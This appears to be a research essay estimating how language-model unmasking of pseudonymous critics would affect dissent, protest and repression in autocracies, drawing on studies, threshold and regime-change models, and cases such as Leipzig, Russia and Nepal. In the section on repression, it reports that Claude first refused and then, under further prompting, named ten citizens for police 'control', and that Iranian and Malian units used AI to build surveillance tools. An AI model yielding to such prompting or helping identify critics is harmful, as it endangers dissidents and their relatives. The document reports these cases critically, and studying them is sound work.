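Saudi Arabia has imprisoned many prominent people for what they wrote on Twitter. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel analysed more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017 to find out whether this silenced dissent. Those imprisoned mostly stopped criticising the government after their release. But the arrests drew attention to them and their causes. Their followers criticised the royal family more than before, and some called for regime change.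 Other prominent critics did not fall silent.

The Saudi evidence is a good reason to doubt that fear alone would silence an autocracy's internet users, and Polish dissidents' testimony about their anger at surveillance supports that doubt. But a preacher's imprisonment taught his followers that the state punishes famous people who write under their own names, not that it could identify the followers themselves. A follower who wrote under a pseudonym and had forty followers could still feel fairly safe, and cheap unmasking would take away that reassurance. The arrest of an unknown critic is also less likely to make the news, so it would anger fewer people.

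Hong Kong's national security law, which Beijing imposed on 30 June 2020, threatened a much larger group. It made vaguely defined offences such as secession and subversion punishable by up to life imprisonment. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (Wang and Mayer, 2022) compared 7 million tweets by Hong Kong users with tweets by a random group of other users. After the law took effect, the Hong Kong users were over a third more likely than the others to delete their accounts or restrict who could see them, and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. They also wrote less often about subjects that mainland censors suppress, and this tendency grew over time.

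The law raised the penalty for speech without making anyone easier to identify, so the result is not direct evidence about unmasking. The pandemic had also ended most street protests by then, which left people with less to write about. Still, the deletions are hard to explain except by fear that someone would read old posts.

### How much these studies can show

In South Korea, the effect on the total number of posts was small and soon disappeared, which is a common complaint about research on chilling effects. But totals mix the people who left with the people who arrived, so a forum can stay busy after its original critics have gone. On Flashback, where the researchers could follow the same users, the effect is visible in an average over more than two years. The results may differ because Koreans saw few consequences after the first weeks, while the Swedish journalists named their handful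 of users in February 2015, five months after the first news.

Another complaint is that people may misreport their own behaviour when studies ask about it. In *Does displaying one's IP location influence users' privacy behavior*, for instance, people said they disclosed less about themselves after Weibo introduced location tags. People often claim to care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests, so such answers may exaggerate the effect. The answers could also understate it in an autocracy, where admitting to holding back political opinions is itself risky. Counts of actual posts avoid this problem, and the best of them show falls of about a sixth to a fifth.

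In almost every study, another event coincided with the loss of anonymity. Sweden held a general election four days after the Flashback revelation. When Jansson and von Essen allowed trends before and after the news to differ by when users had registered, the estimated fall in the share of hateful posts shrank only from 1.5 to 1.3 percentage points, but it was no longer statistically significant. Weibo introduced its tags during Shanghai's long lockdown, when public anger and censorship were unusually intense. Such events could explain any one result, but they are a less convincing explanation for all of them, because in Sweden and South Korea the fall appeared among the people who had lost some anonymity and not in the comparison group.

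Most of the evidence from tracking individual users comes from democracies, where the likely punishment was embarrassment, a lawsuit or the loss of a job. An autocracy can imprison people, which should frighten them more. However, its most fearful citizens have probably never posted any criticism, so those who still do are likely to be braver than the average Swede or Korean. The evidence doesn't show which of these differences has the larger effect. In the Saudi and Hong Kong studies, people in Hong Kong became more cautious, but the followers of imprisoned Saudis did not.

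Finally, people can't fear a method they have never heard of. A location tag appears next to every comment, but a language model leaves no sign that it has read someone's posts. Even people who know about the technology may underestimate it, like the volunteer in the dossier study who was sure that his home address had never appeared online. This is a good reason to expect little change in the months after a technical paper appears, but a weaker one once the police start to use the results, because critics can notice officers visiting people who wrote under pseudonyms without understanding how language models work.

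### A range for the fall in critical speech

The figures below are estimates of how much less people would criticise their government online under pseudonyms it can't currently trace, once the police had begun to unmask such people with language models and this was widely known. They give the fall in critical posts over roughly the first year, compared with the same country without the technology. They exclude anyone the police have arrested or personally warned, because any fall in those people's posts would be a direct effect of punishment.

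Casual critics post now and then, usually to a small audience. A reasonable best guess is that they would post 20% less. On the Korean portal, daily posts fell by 16%, and the share of earlier posters who returned within a month was about a sixth lower than in the previous year. The exposed Flashback users wrote about a fifth less. The fall could be only 10% if many casual critics never hear about the technology or soon get used to it, as seems to have happened in South Korea. It could reach 40% if the threat of prison frightens them more than embarrassment frightened the Flashback users, since the margin of error for that estimate already extends to 37%.

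The much larger drop on Weibo is a poor basis for this range because it occurred within days, in one type of comment section and on one type of subject, and the same people could still comment elsewhere.

Committed critics write often and have readers or a cause that they don't want to abandon. The best guess for them is a fall of 5%, because the most frequent posters on the portal that Cho and Kim studied did not withdraw, and the arrest of others did not deter most prominent Saudi critics. The fall could be zero if anger cancels out fear. The upper limit is 20%, because the Flashback users who cut back were those who had written the most hateful posts, and they too had strong opinions.

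The effect on the total number of posts depends on how much each group writes. On the Korean portal's political board, people who wrote more than 15 posts a month produced about three quarters of all posts before the law. The table assumes that committed critics write the same share and, for illustration, that nine in ten critics are casual.

| Fall compared with the same country without cheap unmasking | Low | Best guess | High |
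|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by casual critics | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Posts by committed critics | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| All critical posts | 2.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Number of active critics, if the fall comes entirely from people quitting | 9% | 18.5% | 38% |

The range is a judgement based on a few imperfect comparisons, so the true figure could lie outside it. The last two rows differ because most critics are casual and write few of the critical posts. A forum could therefore lose almost a fifth of its critics but only a tenth of its critical posts. If critics write less without quitting, the number of active critics would fall by less than the table shows.

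How long the fall lasts probably depends on what the police do next. Without visible arrests, people may return within months, as they may have done in South Korea. Regular new cases would remind them of the danger and could also discourage people who had never posted criticism from starting.

These percentages apply only to critics whom the state could not already identify. In the previous section's invented example, there were 45 such critics out of 1,000 in the strong autocracy and 810 out of 1,000 in the weak one. If they write as much as other critics, the best guess of 9% amounts to about 0.4% of all pseudonymous criticism in the strong autocracy and 7% in the weak one.

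## How the loss of anonymity affects collective action

The previous section estimated how many critics would fall silent because they fear for themselves. As they do, fewer people are left speaking out, and some of the remaining critics may then stop too, or stay away from a protest they would otherwise have joined. This indirect effect could be larger than the direct one or close to nothing, depending on how people react to one another.

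### How one cautious person can stop a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a participation threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. People who badly want change or have little to lose have low thresholds. Almost everyone finds it easier to join a larger crowd, partly because the police are less likely to catch any one member.

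Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, nobody would follow the first person, who would riot alone. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

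The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Small changes can matter even if thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, the rule predicts that all 100 people end up joining. If the average rises to 27, the crowd stops growing at three or four people.

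Cheap unmasking could raise thresholds in this way, because it makes people who speak up early easier to identify. But real crowds are probably less fragile than those in Granovetter's model, where people join the moment the crowd reaches their threshold and never before. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) makes joining probabilistic, so people sometimes join too early, hold back or go home again. With a little of this randomness, small differences in who was present mattered much less. Some groups started to act even though no member was willing to act alone, and this happened more readily in large groups.

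If people behave like this, arresting or frightening one early protester rarely determines whether a movement grows. The movement could still stall if people became more cautious overall, because outcomes in Macy and Evtushenko's model depended more closely on how much the group as a whole wanted to act.

### Hidden discontent

People also can't see each other's thresholds. Someone who would march if a tenth of the city did has to guess how many others feel the same, and many of those who do are pretending to be content.

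The economist Timur Kuran calls this pretence preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which makes it look weaker still. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor event makes its opponents appear slightly more numerous.

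If cheap unmasking leads many people to close their pseudonymous accounts, the public sees fewer critics even though no one has changed their mind. A resident who then overestimates his neighbours' loyalty to the government will stay home from a protest, even if most of them would have marched with him.

A government that frightens critics into silence also loses the information in their complaints, so it may not notice growing anger over food prices or a corrupt governor until people start protesting. Protests might then become rarer but harder to foresee.

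Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, some more than others. Complaining under a pseudonym may relieve some of that frustration. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Social media and protest participation*, mention the related argument that online activism can crowd out the street protests that actually threaten autocrats. If so, some people who lose a safe place to complain may eventually protest in public. No study has measured how many would.

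### Leipzig in 1989

Despite the Stasi's informants, the Leipzig protests grew from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands in six weeks. Hollitzer's *15 Jahre Friedliche Revolution* gives the figures for September and October, and Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) gives the figure for November.

| Monday in 1989 | Demonstrators in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 |
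| 2 October | 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 |

The march on 9 October was frightening to join. The local newspaper had printed a threat to stop "counter-revolutionary" actions, with weapons if necessary. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, people were warned at work and at school to stay out of the city centre, and rumours spread of tanks and an order to shoot. About 8,000 members of the security forces were in the city. They did not attack, which Hollitzer credits to the marchers' courage, peacefulness and numbers.

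In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people act on what they learn from others' actions. Each march showed people who had stayed home how many of their fellow citizens rejected the regime. As this became public knowledge, the regime became unable to survive. The demonstrations later dwindled because they revealed less new information.

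The marchers did not need pseudonyms. They walked past the Stasi's local office with their faces uncovered. They also had little need to exchange messages, because they knew people gathered every Monday after the prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. The Stasi searched frantically for organisers, but according to Hollitzer there were none. Even the opposition groups were slow to see what was happening. The sociologist Detlef Pollack (2019) recounts that they met on 24 September to coordinate their plans and agreed to meet again on 22 October. By then Honecker, the party leader, had resigned.

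Earlier that year, the Stasi had found it much easier to identify people. In January 1989, members of several Leipzig groups handed out about 10,000 leaflets calling for a demonstration. Someone saw and reported them, and the Stasi arrested them immediately. About 500 people still came to the demonstration, and the police briefly detained 53. After protests at home and abroad, the government freed everyone it had arrested and dropped the investigations within days. A year before, it had forced some well-known critics to leave the country for six months.

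Leipzig is therefore strong evidence that a state can know who its opponents are and still lose, but weaker evidence that identification doesn't matter, because the government had already become reluctant to punish the people it caught. Tens of thousands of East Germans were also leaving for the West that year, so those who remained knew a good deal about how others felt.

### A model of when a regime falls

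Economists use a simple game to study how the risk of punishment affects a regime's survival. The regime's strength, θ (theta), is the share of the population that must protest to bring it down. A protester loses c whatever happens and gains b if the uprising succeeds. Someone who stays home gains and loses nothing.

Nobody knows the regime's strength, θ, exactly. Each person has a private signal, a slightly inaccurate impression of θ, and protests if the regime looks weak enough. One person's signal leaves him exactly undecided. The signals are precise, so almost everyone's impression is close to his, but he can't tell whether most people think the regime is slightly weaker or slightly stronger than he does. To him, every turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely.

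Let θ* be the strength of a regime exactly on the borderline between falling and surviving. It falls if turnout is at least θ*, and the undecided person gives this a probability of 1 − θ*. He is undecided only if his expected gain equals his cost, so b(1 − θ*) = c. Rearranging gives:

θ* = 1 − c/b

Regimes weaker than this cutoff fall, and stronger ones survive.

The cost of protesting can be split into c = c₀ + pF, where c₀ is the ordinary cost, such as a lost day's pay, p is the chance that the state identifies and punishes a protester, and F is the penalty. Suppose b = 1, c₀ = 0.2 and F = 1. If p is 0.05, the cutoff is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If unmasking raises p to 0.5, the cutoff drops to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Every regime with a strength between 0.3 and 0.75 would have fallen at the lower p but survives at the higher one.

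That huge effect comes from a huge increase in p. For an ordinary marcher, the effect of cheap unmasking may be closer to an increase from 0.05 to 0.08, which lowers the cutoff only from 0.75 to 0.72.

The game also applies the penalty to protesters when they win, although a fallen regime can hardly punish anyone. If protesters face the penalty only when the regime survives, the cutoff becomes (b − c₀)/(b + pF), and the same increase in p, from 0.05 to 0.5, lowers it from 0.76 to 0.53.

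A further assumption is that only protesters benefit when the regime falls. In reality people who stay home gain freedom too, which tempts everyone to let others take the risk. In a small game from Lohmann's 1997 article, ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt, and all ten then gain 1, whether or not they revolted. Each person would lose a random amount between 0 and 1 by revolting, and only he knows how much. He revolts if this loss is smaller than the chance that exactly two others revolt, which is the only case where his choice decides the result.

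Lohmann finds three outcomes in which everyone's expectations are correct. In the first, nobody revolts. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of about 3.6%, and the revolt succeeds 0.5% of the time. In the third, each person revolts with a probability of about 28%, and the revolt succeeds 57% of the time. The people and their grievances are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from what they expect of one another.

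In Lohmann's example, adding an expected penalty of 0.1 for everyone who protests lowers the highest possible chance of success from 57% to 33%. If the added penalty is 0.12, the only remaining outcome is that everyone stays at home. An example with ten imaginary people can't predict what would happen in a real country, but it shows how a gradual rise in risk could cause protest to collapse suddenly.

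### Why the first protesters face the greatest risk

So far p has been the same for a crowd of 50 and a crowd of 50,000. But a state has a limited number of police officers, judges and prison cells. Suppose two states can each punish at most 1,000 people for taking part in a protest, but one can identify 5% of protesters and the other can identify half.

| Protesters | Identified at 5% | Identified at 50% | Chance of punishment at 5% | Chance of punishment at 50% |
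|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 70,000 | 3,500 | 35,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Better identification makes a small protest ten times as dangerous for the people who join it, but it adds no danger in a crowd of 20,000 or more, because the state already has more names than it can act on.

A similar limit nearly eliminates the effect of identification in the regime-change game. If the state can punish at most 1% of the population, the undecided person, who considers every turnout equally likely, faces an expected risk of 0.01 × [1 + ln(p/0.01)], where p is now the chance of punishment in a small crowd. This table compares the results, with the other numbers unchanged.

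| Version of the game | Cutoff when p = 0.05 | Cutoff when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every protester risks the penalty | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Protesters risk the penalty only if the regime survives | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| The state can punish at most 1% of the population | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The last row probably understates the harm of identification. In the game everyone decides at once, so a protest can be enormous from the start. Most real protests start small, and their first members can't be sure that a large crowd will come to protect them. If they stay at home, the crowd never reaches the size at which the police run out of cells. Cheap identification therefore matters most for people who act early or call on others to act.

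AI unmasking is also better suited to finding organisers than ordinary marchers. An organiser has to publish something if she wants strangers to come. Someone who marches without posting about it leaves no text to analyse, so the police would need cameras, phone records or informants to identify him.

The Chinese government seems to worry more about organisers than about critics in general. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that harsh criticism of the government often stayed on social media, while censors deleted posts that could bring people together in the streets, including posts that supported the government. They got similar results in a 2014 experiment in which they submitted their own posts to Chinese sites. A government with these priorities would probably first unmask people who announce gatherings or lead large groups. There are far fewer of them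 than there are critics, so the state could investigate each match carefully.

### How a social network helped protesters in Russia

The VK study is one of the best attempts to measure whether online networks increase protest. VK is Russia's most popular social network, and tens of thousands of Russians protested in December 2011 after widespread fraud in a parliamentary election. Simply comparing protest in cities with many and few VK users would mislead, because residents who like new technology may also be more political.

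In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) found that 10% more users of the Russian social network VK in a city raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. They estimated this effect from the way VK first spread. Pavel Durov founded it in 2006 after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives from their home towns. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years than in earlier or later ones therefore tended to have more VK users in 2011.

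They later discovered that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023, *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*). The analysis controlled for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, these two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and Durov's cohort no longer predicted VK use well enough to be useful. A measure of the strength of this prediction fell from about 11 to 0.7, and 10 is a common minimum.

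Enikolopov and his coauthors prefer to use driving distances instead of straight-line distances, which raises the statistic to 14. The estimates are then close to the original ones but very imprecise.

| Effect of 10% more VK users | Original estimate | Corrected estimate | 95% interval for the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a protest | 4.6 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points | 1.6 to 11.6 |
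| Number of protesters | 19% | about 18% | about 1% to 50% |

Driving distance is a sensible measure, since Russian students often travelled by road. But the researchers chose it after finding that the corrected version of their first measure did not work, which calls for some caution. Cities with more students in Durov's cohort still had more protests when the researchers included both corrected distances, which supports their case. The study is still decent evidence that VK increased protest, though it doesn't reliably show by how much.

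Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK increased protest mainly by helping discontented people to coordinate. It doesn't seem to have turned people against the government. Cities with more VK users gave the ruling party, if anything, more votes, and a few weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say they would protest. VK had a larger effect in big cities, where it is harder to arrange a meeting by word of mouth. Protests also tended to be smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. Below a certain number of users, VK had no visible effect, as a threshold model would predict.

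Most of this coordination happened in public. *Social Image, Networks, and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and colleagues, 2017) describes VK groups in almost 90 cities that showed which users planned to attend a protest. The researchers also asked protesters why they had gone, using a method that hid which motives each person had. About 42% had gone because their friends were going, 23% to tell their friends about it, and 11% to blog about it.

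A pseudonym would have weakened all of these motives. Someone may go to a protest because a colleague is going, but is unlikely to go because a stranger called "winter_fox" is. The people who made these protests large were mostly visible to their friends, and therefore to any police officer who opened the group's page, so cheap unmasking could do little to expose them further.

They could risk being visible because Russia in 2011 was much less repressive than it later became. After a rally in May 2012 ended in clashes with the police, dozens of people faced criminal charges and some received long prison sentences. The authorities also pressed Durov to close the protest groups. He refused, and in 2014 he had to sell his share of the company. A harsher government can use a public list of people who plan to attend a protest to decide whom to arrest, so organisers have more reason to hide their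 names.

### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

In an experiment in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang (2019) asked university students how many of their fellow students they expected at an annual pro-democracy march, and then told some of them how many were planning to go. Those who learned that more students were planning to go than they had expected became less likely to attend, apparently because they felt they weren't needed. In threshold models, by contrast, people become more willing to protest when they expect others to come.

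If this were generally true, unmasking would partly defeat its own purpose, because frightening some protesters away would lead others to conclude that the movement needed them more.

But the march was a legal annual event, and a student who joined it ran little risk. A bigger crowd therefore made him hardly any safer and only tempted him to let others march in his place. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, a protester's life could have depended on the size of the crowd. In Russia, where the risk was between these two, friends' participation encouraged people to go. The Hong Kong result is a good reason to doubt that every withdrawal leads to more withdrawals, but we can probably learn little from it about protests where people fear prison.

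### Nepal in September 2025

A more recent uprising, in Nepal, appears at first to show how much protesters depend on pseudonymous coordination. In early September 2025, the government blocked 26 online platforms that had not registered with the authorities, including Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and Discord, a chat service where people usually go by invented usernames. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been sharing pictures of politicians' children living in luxury. On 8 September they marched in Kathmandu, and police killed 19 people. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. More than 70 people died in all.

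Protesters exchanged plans and news on Discord, where the largest protest server had more than 100,000 members. In the days after Oli resigned, members debated who should lead the country and voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September.

Pseudonyms probably mattered less than this suggests. Hami Nepal, the group behind the server, was a known charity, and its founder, Sudan Gurung, called for the protest under his own name. The protesters marched in daylight. Discord played its most famous role after the prime minister left office, when taking part was much less dangerous. The government also fell about a day after the shootings, so police would have had no time to use a list of names even if a language model had produced one.

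Pseudonyms may have mattered more in the preceding weeks, when people were sharing embarrassing pictures of powerful families. Someone with a government job might not have shared them under her own name. But no one has counted how many of the accounts that shared them were pseudonymous, or how many users would have stayed silent without a pseudonym.

Nepal was also an electoral democracy, so Oli's fall was a change of government rather than the turnover of an autocratic regime. An established police state would have had informants among the students and would probably have arrested Gurung before the march.

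### What organisers can do instead

Organisers who can't rely on pseudonyms can move to encrypted groups, where a language model can't read their messages unless someone gives it access. These groups are vulnerable mainly through their members. If one person in a hundred is an informant, roughly the level in East Germany, a randomly assembled group of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. Police can also read the messages on a member's seized phone, and some apps show members' phone numbers to the whole group.

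Encrypted groups work best when they are small and their members already know one another. A small group can plan a protest safely, but because strangers never see its messages, it can't show a discontented taxi driver in another city that thousands of people agree with him, as a public forum can. Moving to private groups therefore protects organisers but leaves much discontent hidden.

Existing communities can partly replace anonymous communication as a way to organize protest. In Leipzig a church provided a regular time and place, and people could come without having read a leaflet. Trade unions, universities and football clubs can do the same if the state has not already taken them over. Such communities depend on trust, and the lasting effects of Stasi spying suggest that informants damage it. They are also local, so a movement that spreads from one to another grows more slowly than one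 that spreads online.

Others may give up secrecy and protest under their own names. Hager and Krakowski suggested that surveillance had this effect in Poland, but the evidence for it was weak after their correction. Open protest is easier for people with some protection, such as a famous writer whose arrest would cause an outcry abroad, than for an unknown nurse who has lost her pseudonym.

Movements can also do without leaders, so that the police have no obvious person to arrest. The Leipzig protests had no leaders, and Lohmann (1994) points to data from Italy and West Germany in which total protests and unorganised protests peaked at the same time. But a leaderless movement still has to agree on where and when to meet. In Leipzig, protesters gathered on Mondays. In Hong Kong in 2019, they often made these plans on Telegram and on LIHKG, a forum where users write under pseudonyms. Such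 a movement could depend on pseudonymity more than one with a famous leader, because thousands of ordinary users do the organising.

### A range for the effect on mass protest

The protests most at risk are those started by people who are unknown to the police, have no church or union behind them, and must reach strangers to succeed. It is unclear how often mass protests in autocracies begin this way. The Leipzig protests did not, the Russian protests of 2011 mostly did not, and the Hong Kong protests of 2019 did to a considerable extent.

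A reasonable best guess is that three in ten mass protests depend on pseudonymous organisers or forums, and that cheap unmasking would prevent one in ten of those, reducing the number of mass protests by 3%. If only one in ten depends on pseudonymity and unmasking prevents one in fifty of those, the reduction is 0.2%. If six in ten depend on it and unmasking prevents three in ten of those, the reduction is 18%. The range is wide because no study has observed a movement after a language model unmasked its organisers, and because small protests can fail for many other reasons before anyone counts them.

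## What limits repression once critics are identified

Once the police know who runs an account, they still have to decide whether the person matters, check that they have identified the right person, and then find and punish them, preferably in a way that frightens others. Language models are most useful for the early steps, which are largely reading and writing reports. The later steps still depend on officials who follow orders.

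### From a name to a punishment

A list of 100,000 critics is of little use until someone separates the organisers from those who only complain. Language models already do some of this sorting. Anthropic describes a Chinese police academy student who asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after more prompting it named ten private citizens for the police to "control" by stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for questioning or watching them closely. In Iran, a security unit used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts.

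An officer can then use an automated dossier to check a match, and a state can add records that no outside researcher has. The Iranian units in Anthropic's report used a shared case-management system called Arman. Each file listed a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action".

Finding someone who lives openly at home is easy and often needs no language model. When a blacklisted Chinese petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the booking system alerts the police in his home county, who send officers to stop him (Xu 2020, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*).

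Punishing critics takes far more labour than identifying them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics. One report claimed that 300 operators worked in a single province. Police arrested and interrogated a young woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Officers might also make false accusations to a critic's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and spread the pictures online as if the posters were genuine.

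The table gives a rough idea of what it would take to deal with 100,000 named critics. It uses the $100 price of the dossiers that Paleka, Lermen and colleagues tested, and assumes an officer works 2,000 hours a year. The hours per case are invented.

| Treatment of each critic | Total for 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| An automated dossier at $100 | $10 million |
| A warning visit that takes 8 officer-hours | 400 officers for a year |
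| An interrogation and case file that take 40 officer-hours | 2,000 officers for a year |
| A one-year prison sentence | 100,000 prison places |

Even 100,000 interrogations would hardly strain China's two million uniformed police. A poor country with a small police force might manage only police visits. Cheap unmasking therefore probably does more to encourage light punishment of many critics than long prison sentences for them.

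Some punishments don't require police. A clerk who turns down a job application needs much less loyalty to the regime than an officer who beats a prisoner. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained a list of several million voters who had signed a petition to remove him from office, and gave officials across the bureaucracy a simple program for looking people up. Xu cites research which found that the earnings of those on the list fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The voters had signed under their own names, but a government could use a list of unmasked critics the same way.

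Xu expects rulers to publicise a few cases as a warning and hide the rest, because a long list of arrests would reveal how many opponents they have. The warnings may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

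### Is any state known to unmask critics with language models?

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have used a language model to identify pseudonymous critics at scale from their writing. States do use these models to monitor critics, mostly people and groups they already knew about.

In the nearest case, an Iranian unit in the city of Qom used Claude to write software that identified the users of a messaging service, matched phone numbers to names, and harvested identities from social networks through a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool. Once built, the tools collected identifying data without needing to interpret anyone's posts. The other Iranian unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, but Anthropic does not say how many had been pseudonymous.

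In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and the consultant had the check for a court order removed. But an officer who wants to identify the author of a Facebook page must first connect the page to a number.

Earlier attempts to get names from a chatbot failed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that one user with apparent links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of Beijing, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information that answered neither question. Other users asked for help with proposals for monitoring tools, including one to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not confirm that any government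 had used these tools.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no state is using AI to unmask critics. Privacy International found that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, and AI companies can see only what happens on their own systems. The Malian platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Klein told Axios that other users had also moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. The Chinese user in OpenAI's 2026 report said that teams in his province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. A state that wanted to unmask its critics quietly would have good reason to use local or open-source models too.

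### Arresting opponents instead of buying support

Evidence on older surveillance technology suggests what rulers do once they can identify their opponents. In Xu's theory, a ruler faces a few radical opponents and many moderate ones, and cannot tell them apart because both hide their views. The radicals need the moderates to join them in mass protests. The ruler can keep the moderates from joining by spending on things everyone values, such as pensions and clinics. This is expensive, but winning over the radicals would cost even more. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, the ruler can imprison them and spend less on everyone else.

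Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase combined population databases with identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures (regions made up of several counties) had finished it by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how county spending changed in the two groups between 1994 and 2007. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu studied this phase using a database with 4,531 usable records of political detentions from 2006 to 2017.

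| Outcome | Difference in counties with surveillance |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Recorded political detentions per county per year | about 0.1 higher, where the average was 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% lower |
| Grain production | 4.7% lower |
| Welfare centres and school pupils | no clear difference |

The range for spending comes from two statistical methods, whose estimates Xu treats as upper and lower bounds. Welfare spending still rose in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security. Xu concludes that these governments chose to spend less on buying support, beyond the money they moved to security.

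Xu describes the rise in detentions as almost a doubling, but it amounts to only about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all 660 pilot counties. The database omits many detentions and would rarely include warnings or harassment. The difference between pilot counties and others had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that the remaining dissidents had learned to hide.

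Other differences between the counties could explain some of these results. The prefectures that finished the first phase early were those that the police ministry commended for excellent work, and ambitious police chiefs may also be good at getting larger budgets. The farming results are harder to attribute to surveillance because the second phase installed city cameras, and a county that is turning into a city will grow less grain with or without them. Xu controlled for the size of local farming and industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

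If Xu is right, cheap unmasking could also harm people who have never criticised anyone, because a ruler who can identify his serious opponents has less reason to pay for clinics. Cutting this spending might eventually turn some moderates against him.

### Facial recognition and later unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether AI surveillance reduces unrest. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 purchases by police and other security bodies from facial-recognition companies.

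Local police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Economic change could have caused both, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people gather but should not directly affect what the police buy. When they counted only the unrest predicted by local weather and by unrest elsewhere in the country, the rise in purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

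Measuring the effect of these purchases was harder, because the places that bought the most technology often had the most unrest. The researchers therefore looked at how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition, though the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about a half. The reduction was larger where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools also made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

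This is some of the best evidence that technology for identifying people can reduce unrest. However, only about a quarter of the events were protests, and few local disputes threaten the national government. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI. Facial recognition identifies people who turn up at a protest. A government that could also unmask the people calling for one could act earlier.

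Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. A ruler who worries about disloyal police might welcome needing fewer of them to watch the population. He still needs officers to make arrests, unless machines do that too.

The purchases also helped the companies that made the technology. Within two years of their first police contract after local unrest, they had produced about 49% more software, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore improve surveillance tools and make them easier to buy in other countries.

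### When the police accuse the wrong people

If a government accuses 100,000 people of running critical accounts and 90% of its accusations are correct, it has wrongly accused 10,000 people. If 47% are correct, as in the earlier example where only one account in a hundred had a match, it has wrongly accused 53,000.

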